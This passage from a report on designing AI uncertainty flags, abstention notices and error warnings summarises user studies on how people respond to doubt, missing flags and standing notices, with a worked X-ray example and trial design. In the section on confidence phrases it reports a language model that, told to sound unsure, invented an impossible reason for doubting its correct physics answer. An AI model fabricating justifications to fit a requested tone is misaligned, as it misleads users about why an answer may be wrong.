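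| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

(For the group without AI, agreement means that people happened to give the same answer.)

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") lowered agreement by six percentage points and raised accuracy by nine, and both effects were statistically significant. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") had smaller effects in the same direction, which were not significant. However, the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results are only weak evidence that first-person wording works better.

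Kim and colleagues then looked separately at questions the AI got right and wrong. With yes-or-no questions, a correct answer means the person agreed with the AI if it was right and rejected its answer if it was wrong.

| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
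| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

People who saw first-person doubt on a right answer agreed with it about as often as the group that never saw any doubt. With impersonal doubt, agreement was about five percentage points lower. In the running example, where the AI is right on 81% of flagged cases, first-person doubt would at these rates raise accuracy on flagged cases by about four points, and impersonal doubt would lower it by about one and a half.

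These estimates are rough because the breakdown was exploratory and each participant saw only about two answers of each kind. In the table, the two phrases also appear to have had different effects. The first-person group rejected more wrong answers even when the AI expressed no doubt (43.6% correct, versus 33.0% in the group that never saw doubt). The phrase may have made them warier of the whole system, which would fit their lower desire to use it. The impersonal group became warier only of answers that expressed doubt, which is closer to the intended effect of a flag.

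The researchers assigned the doubt in this experiment at random, so it did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The same wording would help more if it appeared more often on wrong answers than on right ones. But even when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people gave its wrong answers more often than people working without AI did.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the AI expressed doubt. Of the 186 people who had seen it do so, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer the question, for instance because its sources conflicted. A few suspected other motives, such as avoiding liability or trying to seem human, much like the physician who spoke of an excuse. People in the first-person group were more likely to attribute the doubt to the AI's own limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group). Those in the impersonal group more often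 thought that the question was hard or the evidence mixed. When an input is unusual, the AI's limitations are the correct explanation, because a child's X-ray may be easy to read and still be outside what the software can handle. A designer can make this clearer without using "I" by stating that the software is less reliable.

Doubt also led some people to check answers without being told to. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of answers with doubt and 23% of those without.

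### Matching the phrase to the AI's confidence

An AI can vary its wording with its confidence instead of using a single warning. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied this with 301 participants and three language models, now several generations old. Participants read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

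With the models' normal explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59–0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence did much better, at 0.75–0.78, but the explanations didn't convey it.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three different lengths. Participants' estimates rose with each step in stated confidence. They also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. This is another reason to keep messages short, since a long explanation could make people less wary of a doubtful prediction.

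To match phrases to confidence, Steyvers and colleagues used two thresholds. If p is the model's confidence in its answer, the phrase is

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁,
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂,
- "sure" if p > θ₂.

They applied this rule to the estimates they had already collected rather than running a new experiment, keeping only those where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. People's estimates in this subset were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

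But people's own answers did not become more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. As in the experiments on flags, knowing when to doubt the AI did little to help people who had no better answer.

The explanations also show a risk in letting a language model write its own warning. One question concerned two carts that collide and stick together, and the model correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it made up a reason to fit the tone, adding that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A designer should therefore write the reasons for a flag in advance and have the software choose among them.

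A phrase matched to a model's confidence can be only as informative as that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well confidence signals separate language models' right and wrong answers to factual questions, and finds that the AUROC, a measure of this separation, is usually 0.70–0.85. In one example from the paper, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of its right ones. "I'm not sure" will therefore appear on many right answers, and Fregosi and colleagues' 2026 puzzle experiment suggests that people often fail to adopt right answers worded this way.

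When the input is unusual, the flag should replace any phrase based on confidence. The phrase matched to the 88% score on the healthy baby's thymus would probably be "I am sure". If the aid showed both, the doctor would see a warning and a reassurance about the same finding.

### The words around the message

People also interpret a phrase based on how the AI usually talks. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with several simulated AI agents. Players saw only the beginning of each answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one. Each experiment had 50 participants.

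Players relied less on moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's...", when the agent was usually certain than when it was usually unsure. A mild warning may therefore be enough in software that usually states its findings plainly, while an assistant that hedges every answer would need a stronger one. Designers should remove routine hedges from ordinary output before wording a flag, so that the flag stands out.

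People also relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation, even though the agents expressed the same confidence. So a flag on a dosage or a sales forecast may need plainer wording than one on a written opinion.

Greetings had a smaller effect. Adding a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by less than 2% on average, but it made the agent seem much warmer and somewhat more competent. Leaving pleasantries out of a warning does no harm, so there is little reason to include them. All of these effects might be weaker in practice, because players saw no answer they could judge on its merits.

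Giving people a source to check may matter more than any of these phrases. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study from a 2025 workshop, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz answers from a chatbot. Each answer had a button that opened its source, which either supported the answer or was clearly unrelated. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure".

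| | With "I'm not sure" | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the source | 70% | 30% |
| Adopted the answer, source supported it | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Adopted the answer, source was unrelated | 50.0% | 60.0% |

Among people who opened the source, 58% adopted the answer when the source supported it and 16% when it did not. The phrase seems to have led people to check the evidence, which then guided their decision.

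However, the reported numbers are not very consistent. They imply that people adopted roughly 90% of answers, or more, when they had not opened an unrelated source. If so, the extra checking should have cut adoption of these answers by about 30 percentage points, but adoption fell by only 10. Such gaps are not surprising with six participants and no significance tests. Sohn and colleagues also don't report whether people ended up with more right answers. The chatbot was right half the time, and an answer with an unrelated source could still be correct.

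The large rise in checking is still worth following up. Users could open the source with one click, whereas users told to "use your judgement" have to find their own way to check. For an X-ray, the equivalent might be a button that opens the patient's previous images or a reference image of a normal chest at the same age. Unlike the training images that physicians in Radensky and colleagues' study found unhelpful, these would help the doctor judge the patient rather than the AI.

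### A message on one case or a standing notice

Many products carry a permanent notice that the AI can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such notices at the University of Deusto in Spain, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants sorted images of fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled the first 60 samples, and it was wrong on all ten in which one particular colour outnumbered the other 60 to 40. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI. This tested whether they had picked up its mistake.

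| Experiment | Notice at the start | Errors on that kind of sample, with the AI on | Errors afterwards, with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
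| | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| | None | 35% | 24% |
| | Same notice, but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

(The figures for experiment 2 are averages over two versions of the task.)

In the second experiment, the notice roughly halved the errors that people copied from the AI, both while it was on and afterwards. The first experiment gives some support for stating an error rate, but the only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group with no notice, in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. "20% wrong" did better than "80% correct", but not significantly, so the difference could be chance.

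In the third experiment, however, warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly in either phase. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the notice reduced the bias people picked up, because once the AI was turned off, only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used it. This evidence is indirect, but in all three experiments warned participants made fewer errors after the AI was turned off, so a modest benefit seems likely.

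While the AI was on, the notice in the third experiment reduced errors only slightly. People without AI made errors on 4% of these samples, compared with 35% for unwarned people with AI and 32% for warned people with AI.

In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants in both AI-assisted groups said they had noticed the AI's errors, and on average they put the error rate at 19–20%, close to the true 17%. But knowing the overall rate doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust the AI on a particular sample. A message on the 60-to-40 samples would have helped them decide, and they could have checked it by looking at the colours. Vicente and Matute did not test such a message, so it is plausible but unproven here that a flag works better than a standing notice.

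A standing notice is still easy to add, and it covers errors that no detector finds. But the flag should be worded differently, because "AI results may be inaccurate" is true of every case.

### Rewriting a poor message

Suppose that the adult X-ray software has marked the healthy four-month-old's thymus as diseased lung, with a score of 88%, and shows this warning:

> Anomaly detected: input out of distribution (score 0.93). AI results may be inaccurate. Please use clinical judgement.

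The first sentence uses a technical term and a number that the doctor can't interpret. Replacing them with "Patient is 4 months old; this software is for ages 19 and over" describes the unusual feature in words any doctor understands. The software can take the age from the patient's record. A detector that only measures how far an image is from the training data can't identify the cause, so its message should be no more specific than "This image looks unlike the X-rays this software learned from".

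The second sentence should state what the unusual feature means for this prediction. For a baby, it could be "It can mistake a normal thymus for disease", so the doctor knows which mistake to look for. If the software had reported an enlarged heart instead, the sentence could be "In children, about 9 in 10 of its enlarged-heart findings are wrong", based on Shin and colleagues' count. Such sentences need data on the patient's group. If there is none, writing "Its accuracy at this age is unknown" is more honest than guessing.

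The third sentence tells doctors to use their judgement, which they would do anyway. It could instead name an action, such as "Check the marked area before you accept or dismiss this finding." This wording includes "dismiss" because some physicians in the study by Radensky and colleagues disregarded the AI when they saw such an alert.

Finally, the reduced reliability should come first, in case the doctor reads only the first few words. The flag then becomes:

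> **This software is less reliable for this patient**, who is 4 months old. It is meant for ages 19 and over and can mistake a normal thymus for disease. Check the marked area before you accept or dismiss this finding.

If the software abstains on the whole image, there is no finding to check. The main danger is that the doctor takes the missing result as good news, so the message has to rule that out:

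> **The AI gave no result** because the patient is 4 months old and the software is for ages 19 and over. The image may be normal or abnormal. It needs a full reading, as it would without the software.

In a partial abstention, the software might withhold only the heart result and show the rest. The message should then appear in the place where the heart result would have been, because the other findings may draw attention away from the gap:

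> **This tool gives no heart size result for any patient under 19.** The heart may be normal or enlarged. Assess it yourself, even if another finding explains the symptoms.

The words "for any patient" make clear that the missing heart result doesn't indicate what the software found, as long as the software hides that result for every child.

The changes differ in how much evidence supports them:

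| Change | Where it appears | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name what is unusual | All three messages | Experiment: warnings about outlying values improved numerical predictions. Plain wording rests on interviews. |
| State that the result is less reliable | Flag | Experiment: expressed doubt reduced agreement with wrong answers. The users were lay people with a search tool. |
| Name the likely mistake | Flag | Experiment: descriptions of where an AI fails helped people in other tasks. The exact sentence is judgement. |
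| Tell the user to check before accepting or dismissing | Flag | Judgement. Doubt led people to check more even without an instruction. |
| Announce that there is no result | Whole-case abstention | Experiment: a notice improved accuracy on animal pictures. |
| Add "may be normal or abnormal" (or "enlarged") | Both abstentions | Judgement. Experiment shows more missed treatments after partial abstention, but no wording that prevents them. |
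| Add "even if another finding explains the symptoms" | Partial abstention | Judgement, based on a suspected cause of those misses. |
| Put the reduced reliability first | Flag | Judgement. |
| Keep it short | All three messages | Interviews, and an experiment in which longer explanations raised confidence without improving discernment. |

The flag leaves out "I'm not sure", although first-person doubt had the clearest effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In X-ray software, the phrase could sound like the excuse that one physician complained about, and it might make doctors less willing to use the software at all. It suits a chat assistant that already writes in the first person, and the developer of one could reasonably begin with "I'm not sure about this one, because...", followed by the same three parts.

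## Keeping users alert to cases without a flag

Even a well-worded flag helps only with the errors it appears on. In the running example, 87 of the AI's 120 errors are on cases without a flag. If users conclude that an unflagged prediction is safe, they may catch fewer of those errors than they would with software that never showed flags.

### How much a missing flag should reassure

Users are right to take some reassurance from a missing flag, as long as the detector flags wrong predictions more often than right ones. Let e be the AI's overall error rate, w the share of its wrong predictions that carry a flag, and r the share of its right predictions that carry one. By Bayes' rule,

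chance of an error without a flag = e(1 − w) / (e(1 − w) + (1 − e)(1 − r)).

In the running example, e is 12%, w is 33 out of 120 (27.5%), and r is 137 out of 880 (15.6%). The chance of an error in an unflagged case is therefore 10.5%, about an eighth lower than the overall rate. A doctor who normally spends 80 seconds on an X-ray and adjusts that time in proportion to the risk would spend 70 seconds on an unflagged one.

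If the detector flagged 80% of the errors and the same share of right predictions, the chance of an error without a flag would be only 3.1%. How reassuring the absence of a flag should be depends heavily on w, which users rarely know. They may hear that the detector finds 80% of unusual cases, as it does in the running example, and assume it finds 80% of errors.

### How much lost attention cancels the benefit

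Suppose that a user without flags catches half of the 120 errors and misses 60. With flags, the same user catches two thirds of the 33 flagged errors and misses 11. If c is the catch rate on unflagged errors, the total number missed is

11 + 87 × (1 − c).

If c stays at 50%, the user misses about 54 errors, five or six fewer than without the flags. The benefit disappears when 87 × (1 − c) reaches 49, at a catch rate of 44%, and below that the flags do net harm. Neither the user nor a supervisor would be likely to notice a fall from 50% to 44%, which means missing one more in every 16 unflagged errors.

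In general, if flags raise the catch rate on flagged errors by g, they do net harm once the catch rate on unflagged errors falls by more than

g × (flagged errors / unflagged errors).

The table applies this to detectors that flag different shares of the 120 errors, with the same catch rates as before.

| Errors with a flag | Flagged errors missed | Errors without a flag | Catch rate on these below which flags do harm |
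|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (10%) | 4 | 108 | 48% |
| 33 (27.5%) | 11 | 87 | 44% |
| 60 (50%) | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| 96 (80%) | 32 | 24 | None |

Flags from the detector in the last row would help even if the user missed every unflagged error, but almost any loss of attention would cancel the benefit of flags from the detector in the first row.

These figures ignore wrongful corrections, where a user changes a right prediction to a wrong one. Counting them could make the flags look better or worse. Flags may lead users to change some of the 137 right predictions they appear on. But trust in predictions without a flag may also stop users from changing some of the 743 that are right. If that trust stopped a change in just 1% of those cases, it would prevent seven wrong decisions, more than the number of errors the flags help users catch.

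### How people respond to a missing warning

Meyer distinguished between responding to a warning and responding to its absence. How closely users examine a flagged prediction should depend on how often flagged predictions are wrong, while their trust in an unflagged prediction should depend on how often unflagged predictions are right. A detector can be correct nearly every time it flags a prediction and still miss most errors.

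People adjust only roughly to how reliable an aid is. In Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, students used a warning light to help them look for visual signals in a task that resembled controlling a production process. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. People can also put too little trust in the absence of an alarm. In Dixon and colleagues' study, students whose alarm gave false alarms but never missed a failure apparently kept watching the gauge between alarms.

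More direct evidence comes from warnings on social media. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested whether putting warnings on some false headlines makes people more inclined to believe headlines without warnings. For their first experiment, in 2017, they had 5,271 people rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. About half of the participants saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time, on six of the false headlines.

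The label lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among headlines without a label, the average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The increase for unlabelled headlines was statistically significant but tiny. Pennycook and colleagues suspect that many participants overlooked the label or didn't understand it.

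The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture. In it, 1,568 people who sometimes share political content said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on most of the true headlines.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
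| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

The "FALSE" stamps made people less willing to share the stamped headlines but more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this side effect. Among participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38% said they believed fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16% of those who saw both kinds of stamp.

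Pennycook and colleagues show with a mathematical model that a perfectly rational reader would also trust unstamped headlines more. Suppose, for simplicity, that fact-checkers make no mistakes. If b is the reader's belief that a headline is true, and q is the chance that someone has checked it, the reader's belief after seeing no stamp should be

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − q)),

which is always higher than b. In the second experiment, half of the headlines were true and participants knew that fact-checkers had checked three quarters of them. With these values, the belief rises from 50% to 80%, and 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were indeed true. If true headlines get stamps as well, a missing stamp shows only that nobody checked the headline, and the belief returns to b.

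The experiments show that people draw conclusions from silence, but not that those conclusions are too strong. An AI aid's silence may be much less informative than the silence in these experiments. In the running example, a missing flag raises the chance that the prediction is right only from 88% to 89.5%. Users would be badly overconfident if they responded to a missing flag as strongly as readers should respond to silence in the headline experiment. This is a reasonable worry because Meyer's students adjusted only partially.

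The size of the effect can be compared with the break-even. Suppose the effect on unmarked errors is k times the effect on marked ones. Warnings then do net harm if the share of errors they mark is below

k / (1 + k).

Pennycook and colleagues put k at roughly one third in both experiments, which gives a minimum share of 25%. In the second experiment, sharing of false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points for those without a stamp and fell by 13.7 points for those with one. These figures make k about 0.47 and the minimum share 32%, close to the one third that the researchers give. The flags in the running example mark 27.5% of errors, which is between 25% and 32%, so an effect of this size on an AI's users would cancel most or all of the flags' benefit.

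The effect of a missing warning may well be smaller for an AI aid than for fact-checked headlines. A "FALSE" stamp is a verdict, while a flag means only that a prediction is less reliable, so its absence is less reassuring. Pennycook and colleagues also expect a weaker effect when people believe that most items go unchecked. But an AI aid's detector scores every case, which could make the absence of a flag more persuasive.

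### Highlighting, removing or blurring doubtful text

The same problem can arise within a single answer from an AI language model, where only some sentences may carry a warning. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested several ways of handling doubtful text with 148 employees of a technology company. Each participant read AI-written biographies of four little-known people, then judged whether a statement about each person was correct, with the option of checking a linked Wikipedia page. The biographies contained about 34 facts on average, 43% of them wrong.

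One group saw the original text. A second saw the wrong facts highlighted in orange, and a third saw the correct facts highlighted in blue. A fourth saw "[..]" in place of the wrong facts, and a fifth saw vaguer wording instead, such as "another country in the 1950s" for a wrong city and year.

| | Original | Wrong facts highlighted | Correct facts highlighted | Wrong facts removed | Wrong facts blurred |
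|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Perceived correctness of the answer (1–5) | 3.15 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Statements judged correctly | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Opened the Wikipedia page | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |

Removing or blurring the wrong facts raised trust significantly compared with the other three designs. Participants in these two groups also judged more statements correctly than those who saw the wrong facts highlighted. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they opened the Wikipedia page or in how much they wanted to use the AI.

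Participants who saw highlighting judged statements correctly 66% of the time, less often than those who saw no marks, although the difference was not significant. This is odd because the orange marks, which were based on human fact-checkers' labels instead of a detector, covered every wrong fact. A reader who rejected the marked facts and accepted all the others could have judged every statement correctly. Participants evidently did not treat the marks as reliable, so over-trusting the unmarked text can't have been their main problem.

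The higher trust in the other two groups was deserved, because their texts had no wrong facts left. A real detector would miss some. If it found four fifths of the wrong facts and removed no correct ones, about three of the 22 remaining facts would still be wrong, in a text that looks cleaner than the original. "[..]" at least shows readers that the AI had trouble with this person, while blurred wording gives them no sign of it. Do and Geyer assumed the labels were accurate and call for research on what happens when they are wrong. Designers should wait for that research before removing or blurring text in high-stakes uses.

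Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, studied highlighting in AI-written search answers with a much larger sample of 4,927 participants, representative of US adults. One group saw some answers with only low-certainty text highlighted, in orange, and others with high-certainty text also highlighted, in green. Both designs lowered trust compared with plain AI answers, and orange alone lowered it more.

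Participants who saw highlights also spent less time evaluating the results and clicked on fewer links. This is unexpected because people who trusted the AI less generally took longer over its answers. Those who saw highlights may have relied on the colours for part of the checking, or they may have dismissed the answer and moved on. Li and Aral asked about trust in the whole answer, so their data can't show whether people became less careful with the unmarked parts.

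### How many unflagged errors people catch

Few experiments directly compare how many unflagged AI errors people catch when other cases are flagged and when none are. A 2023 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which used medical questions, comes close. When the AI gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, people who saw it express doubt about other answers in the first person did better than people who never saw any doubt. People who saw impersonal doubt about other answers did about as well as those who never saw any.

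Expressing doubt about some answers did not noticeably reduce how many unmarked errors people caught, which is some evidence against the idea that people trust an answer more when it has no flag. But each participant saw only about two unmarked errors, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop of six percentage points, enough to cancel the benefit of the flags in the running example. People did seem to agree with right answers more often when the AI expressed no doubt about them, with agreement rising from 88.5% to between 92% and 95%. The absence of doubt may therefore have reassured people somewhat, and this seems to have done more good than harm.

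More recent studies mostly measure trust, or how people handle errors when no case carries a flag. They still help to show whether users would learn from experience that an unflagged case can be wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people AI explanations with reasoning errors. Participants who missed an error trusted the AI about as much as people who saw reasoning without errors. Someone who misses an unflagged error has no reason to be more careful next time.

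Noticing an assistant's errors may not be enough to make users distrust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants had an assistant that argued for false claims and received no feedback on their answers. They were persuaded less often than people whose helpful assistant argued for true claims, yet by the last trial both groups were equally likely to trust their assistant. The researchers suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

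People also vary a lot in how carefully they check when there are no flags. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that many participants often verified a language model's answers even when it showed no uncertainty, because they knew that AI makes mistakes. But in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 users of an AI tool for reviewing research said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. Flags could hardly make these users check less, so the break-even matters more for people who do check.

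Some errors are also easier to see than others. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied beginners who made charts with ChatGPT. They rarely verified a chart unless something looked wrong, and ChatGPT did not identify a problem in any of the 42 cases where the chart was unusable or hard to use. On an X-ray, users would check a mark outside the body even without a flag, but they might not check a plausible mark on the wrong part of the lung.

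### When less checking is justified

Doctors have good reason to give unflagged cases less attention. Their time is limited, and in the running example flagged predictions are nearly twice as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones. Suppose a doctor has time to take a second look at 170 of 1,000 cases. A random 170 would include about 20 errors, while the 170 flagged cases include 33. If the doctor chooses the flagged cases, the other 830 get no second look but still get the usual first one.

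Cutting the usual check is riskier, because it affects all 87 unflagged errors. As a rough guide, the earlier rule for flags, with the values assumed there, makes a second look worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10%. The average unflagged prediction has a 10.5% chance of being wrong, so the lack of a flag is no reason to skip a second look if the user has time for one. If the detector flagged 80% of errors, the chance would be 3.1%, and the user could reasonably skip the second look.

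Less checking can improve accuracy if the AI is better than its users on unflagged cases. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, accuracy was 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and 72.3% when people could overrule it on every case. In Do and Geyer's experiment, people who saw wrong facts highlighted would also have done better if they had trusted the unmarked text completely.

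Both examples depend on accurate signals. Agarwal and colleagues had adjusted the AI's probabilities to match its accuracy, and Do and Geyer's marks were perfect by design. A designer who wants users to check less therefore needs evidence that the error rate for unflagged cases is low, measured where those users work. The harm from a missed error also has to be modest. Someone who reviews 800 sales forecasts a week can probably leave the unflagged ones unchecked, because a forecast that is off by a few units does little harm. The harm from a missed pneumonia may far outweigh the time saved.

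The time saved on unflagged cases also has to go to the difficult ones. If a clinic responds to flags by scheduling more patients per hour, users will check unflagged cases less without checking flagged ones more, and in the running example the flags would then only do harm.

### Four remedies

Stamping verified headlines "TRUE" is the only remedy here that researchers have shown to remove an implied truth effect. It worked because headlines could be marked false, marked true or left unchecked. Most AI aids have only two categories, flagged and unflagged. Endorsing every unflagged case, as in *Warnings and Endorsements*, would not add a third category, and it would also reassure users about the 87 unflagged errors.

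A designer can create a third kind of case by marking only predictions that have passed a stricter test, such as agreement with an independent second reading. Suppose 300 of the 830 unflagged cases earn a mark and six of those predictions are wrong. The error rate is then 2% for marked cases and 15% for the 530 with neither a mark nor a flag, so a user should check those 530 more carefully than an average case. This works only if the mark reflects a real test. In Li and Aral's experiment, links to sources raised trust in AI answers just as much when the links were broken or invented. In Do and Geyer's study, highlighting correct facts in blue brought no measurable benefit.

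The relevant figure to give users is the share of the AI's errors that appear without a flag. In the running example, "The detector misses 20% of unusual images" would be accurate but would suggest that the flags catch far more of the errors than they do. "About 7 in 10 of the AI's errors appear without a flag" describes what the user needs to watch for. This statement takes almost no effort to add and can go in the training material and on the start screen.

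The evidence that such a statement works is weak. Pennycook and colleagues told participants in their second experiment that some unstamped headlines had not been checked, and the implied truth effect still appeared, although some of it was justified. Vicente and Matute's notices about AI errors had mixed results. In one of their experiments, people who estimated the AI's error rate quite accurately still copied its mistakes. The statement should therefore supplement another remedy.

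If a doctor records a finding before seeing the AI's prediction, the absence of a flag can't make that first reading less careful. Asking for the user's judgement first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding steps that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. *Usable Is Not Enough* cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced overreliance, but people found them less useful than interfaces that let them act faster. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), this work used incorrect AI suggestions in decisions about nutrition. It therefore tested how people respond to wrong suggestions that carry no flag, but not when other cases are flagged.

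A user's first judgement can also reveal an error that the detector missed, if it disagrees with the AI's answer. On the Serengeti pictures that the AI got wrong, a single volunteer was right almost four fifths of the time. If doctors did as well on the 87 unflagged errors, they would disagree with the AI on about 68 of them. To correct these errors, doctors would still have to stick to their own reading, and overconfident doctors might do so even when the AI is right.

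The main drawback of asking for the doctor's judgement first is time, because the doctor must read every case in full and the AI can no longer save work by pointing to the area of interest. A compromise is to ask for a first judgement on a random tenth of cases, without saying in advance which ones. That would keep doctors in practice, but whether they would take the same care with the other nine tenths is unknown. If the tool is meant to catch what a doctor overlooked, asking first on every case may add little time, since the doctor would read the image anyway.

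The software can occasionally plant a known error by showing an old case on which the AI was wrong and the detector gave no flag. After the user decides, it reveals the right answer. Without this, users may never learn from unflagged errors, because nobody tells them about the ones they missed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* concludes that people need authoritative feedback before they turn their suspicions into doubt about the system. That supports giving the answer immediately, but it doesn't show that planted errors would help users catch more real ones.

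How often to plant errors depends on how common real ones are. In the running example, a doctor who reads 50 X-rays a day already meets about four unflagged errors. When a second reading or later test settles the answer, the doctor may learn as much from feedback on these real cases as from planted ones. With an aid that is wrong once in 500 cases, a doctor could go weeks without meeting an error and would get regular practice only from planted cases.

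The planted cases should include different kinds of error, or users will learn to look only for enlarged hearts in children. Some should be old cases on which the AI was right, so that users don't learn to reject whatever it reports. The software must also keep planted cases out of real patients' records and notify users that such cases exist. Users who found out by accident might start to treat every surprising X-ray as a test.

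## Testing the signal with users and monitoring it in service

Users may respond in unexpected ways even when a designer has chosen the threshold carefully, worded the flag clearly and planted known errors. Only a trial with real users can reveal such effects. Before collecting data, Jabbour and colleagues registered the hypothesis that clinicians would be as accurate as they were without AI if the AI hid its wrong predictions. In the survey, however, they missed more treatments.

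### Five arms

An arm is a group of participants who all work with the same version of the software. Five arms cover the main questions:

| Arm | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| No AI | The case only |
| AI without flags | Every prediction |
| AI with flags | Every prediction, with a flag wherever the detector places one |
| AI that withholds | An abstention notice on the cases that would carry a flag, predictions on the rest |
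| AI with random flags | Every prediction, with the same number of flags on cases picked by lottery |

Comparing AI with flags to AI without flags measures the effect of the flags. Comparing AI that can withhold its answer to no AI tests whether people decide after an abstention as they would without AI. Each participant should be in only one arm, because someone who has worked with flags may still find their absence reassuring once the flags are removed. Separate arms also avoid the order problem in Jabbour and colleagues' survey, where every clinician judged the cases without AI first.

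Random flags make it possible to separate the effect of being interrupted from the effect of the information in a flag. In the running example, 170 random flags would fall on about 20 of the AI's errors, while the detector's flags fall on 33. Suppose users catch half of the errors without a flag, 60% with a random flag and two thirds with one from the detector. The interruption alone then explains ten of the 17 percentage points gained with the detector's flags. For the same number of interruptions, users would catch about two extra errors per 1,000 cases with random flags and five or six with the detector's.

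Both kinds of flag need the same wording for this comparison, and the wording has to apply to any case. "Look at this image again before you decide" would work, but "This patient is 4 months old" would not, so the more specific message needs a separate trial arm. Random flags should be used only in trials on old cases, where they can't affect a patient's care.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, placed abstentions at random for a similar reason. Their 455 participants each made eight financial decisions, choosing an option each time before seeing the AI's response. One group always received advice, while the other saw "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the third to the sixth. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether their choices were right. On the last two decisions,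 both groups received advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their own expertise highest | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| The other 340 | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The abstentions changed how people used advice on other decisions, so a trial has to measure the cases the AI answers as well as those it declines. The effect differed significantly between the two groups, although the five-point drop among the 340 could be due to chance. The two effects almost exactly cancel when weighted by group size, so abstaining would have appeared to make no difference on average. A designer should therefore recruit people like the intended users and decide in advance which groups to examine separately.

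### What to measure

The catch rate for wrong predictions and the number of wrongful corrections to right ones show how well users handle the predictions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls a catch a "corrective override" and a wrongful correction a "detrimental override". Its participants answered a yes-or-no question, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer chose the right one. With several possible diagnoses, a user can reject a wrong prediction and still choose a wrong diagnosis, so the trial should count a catch only if the final decision is right.

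The trial needs to measure both outcomes separately for flagged and unflagged cases. The detector should run in every arm, including those where its flags are hidden from users, so that "unflagged error" refers to the same X-rays throughout.

It should also record the direction of the final errors, because overall accuracy can hide a shift from one kind to another. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia:

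| | AI without flags | AI with flags |
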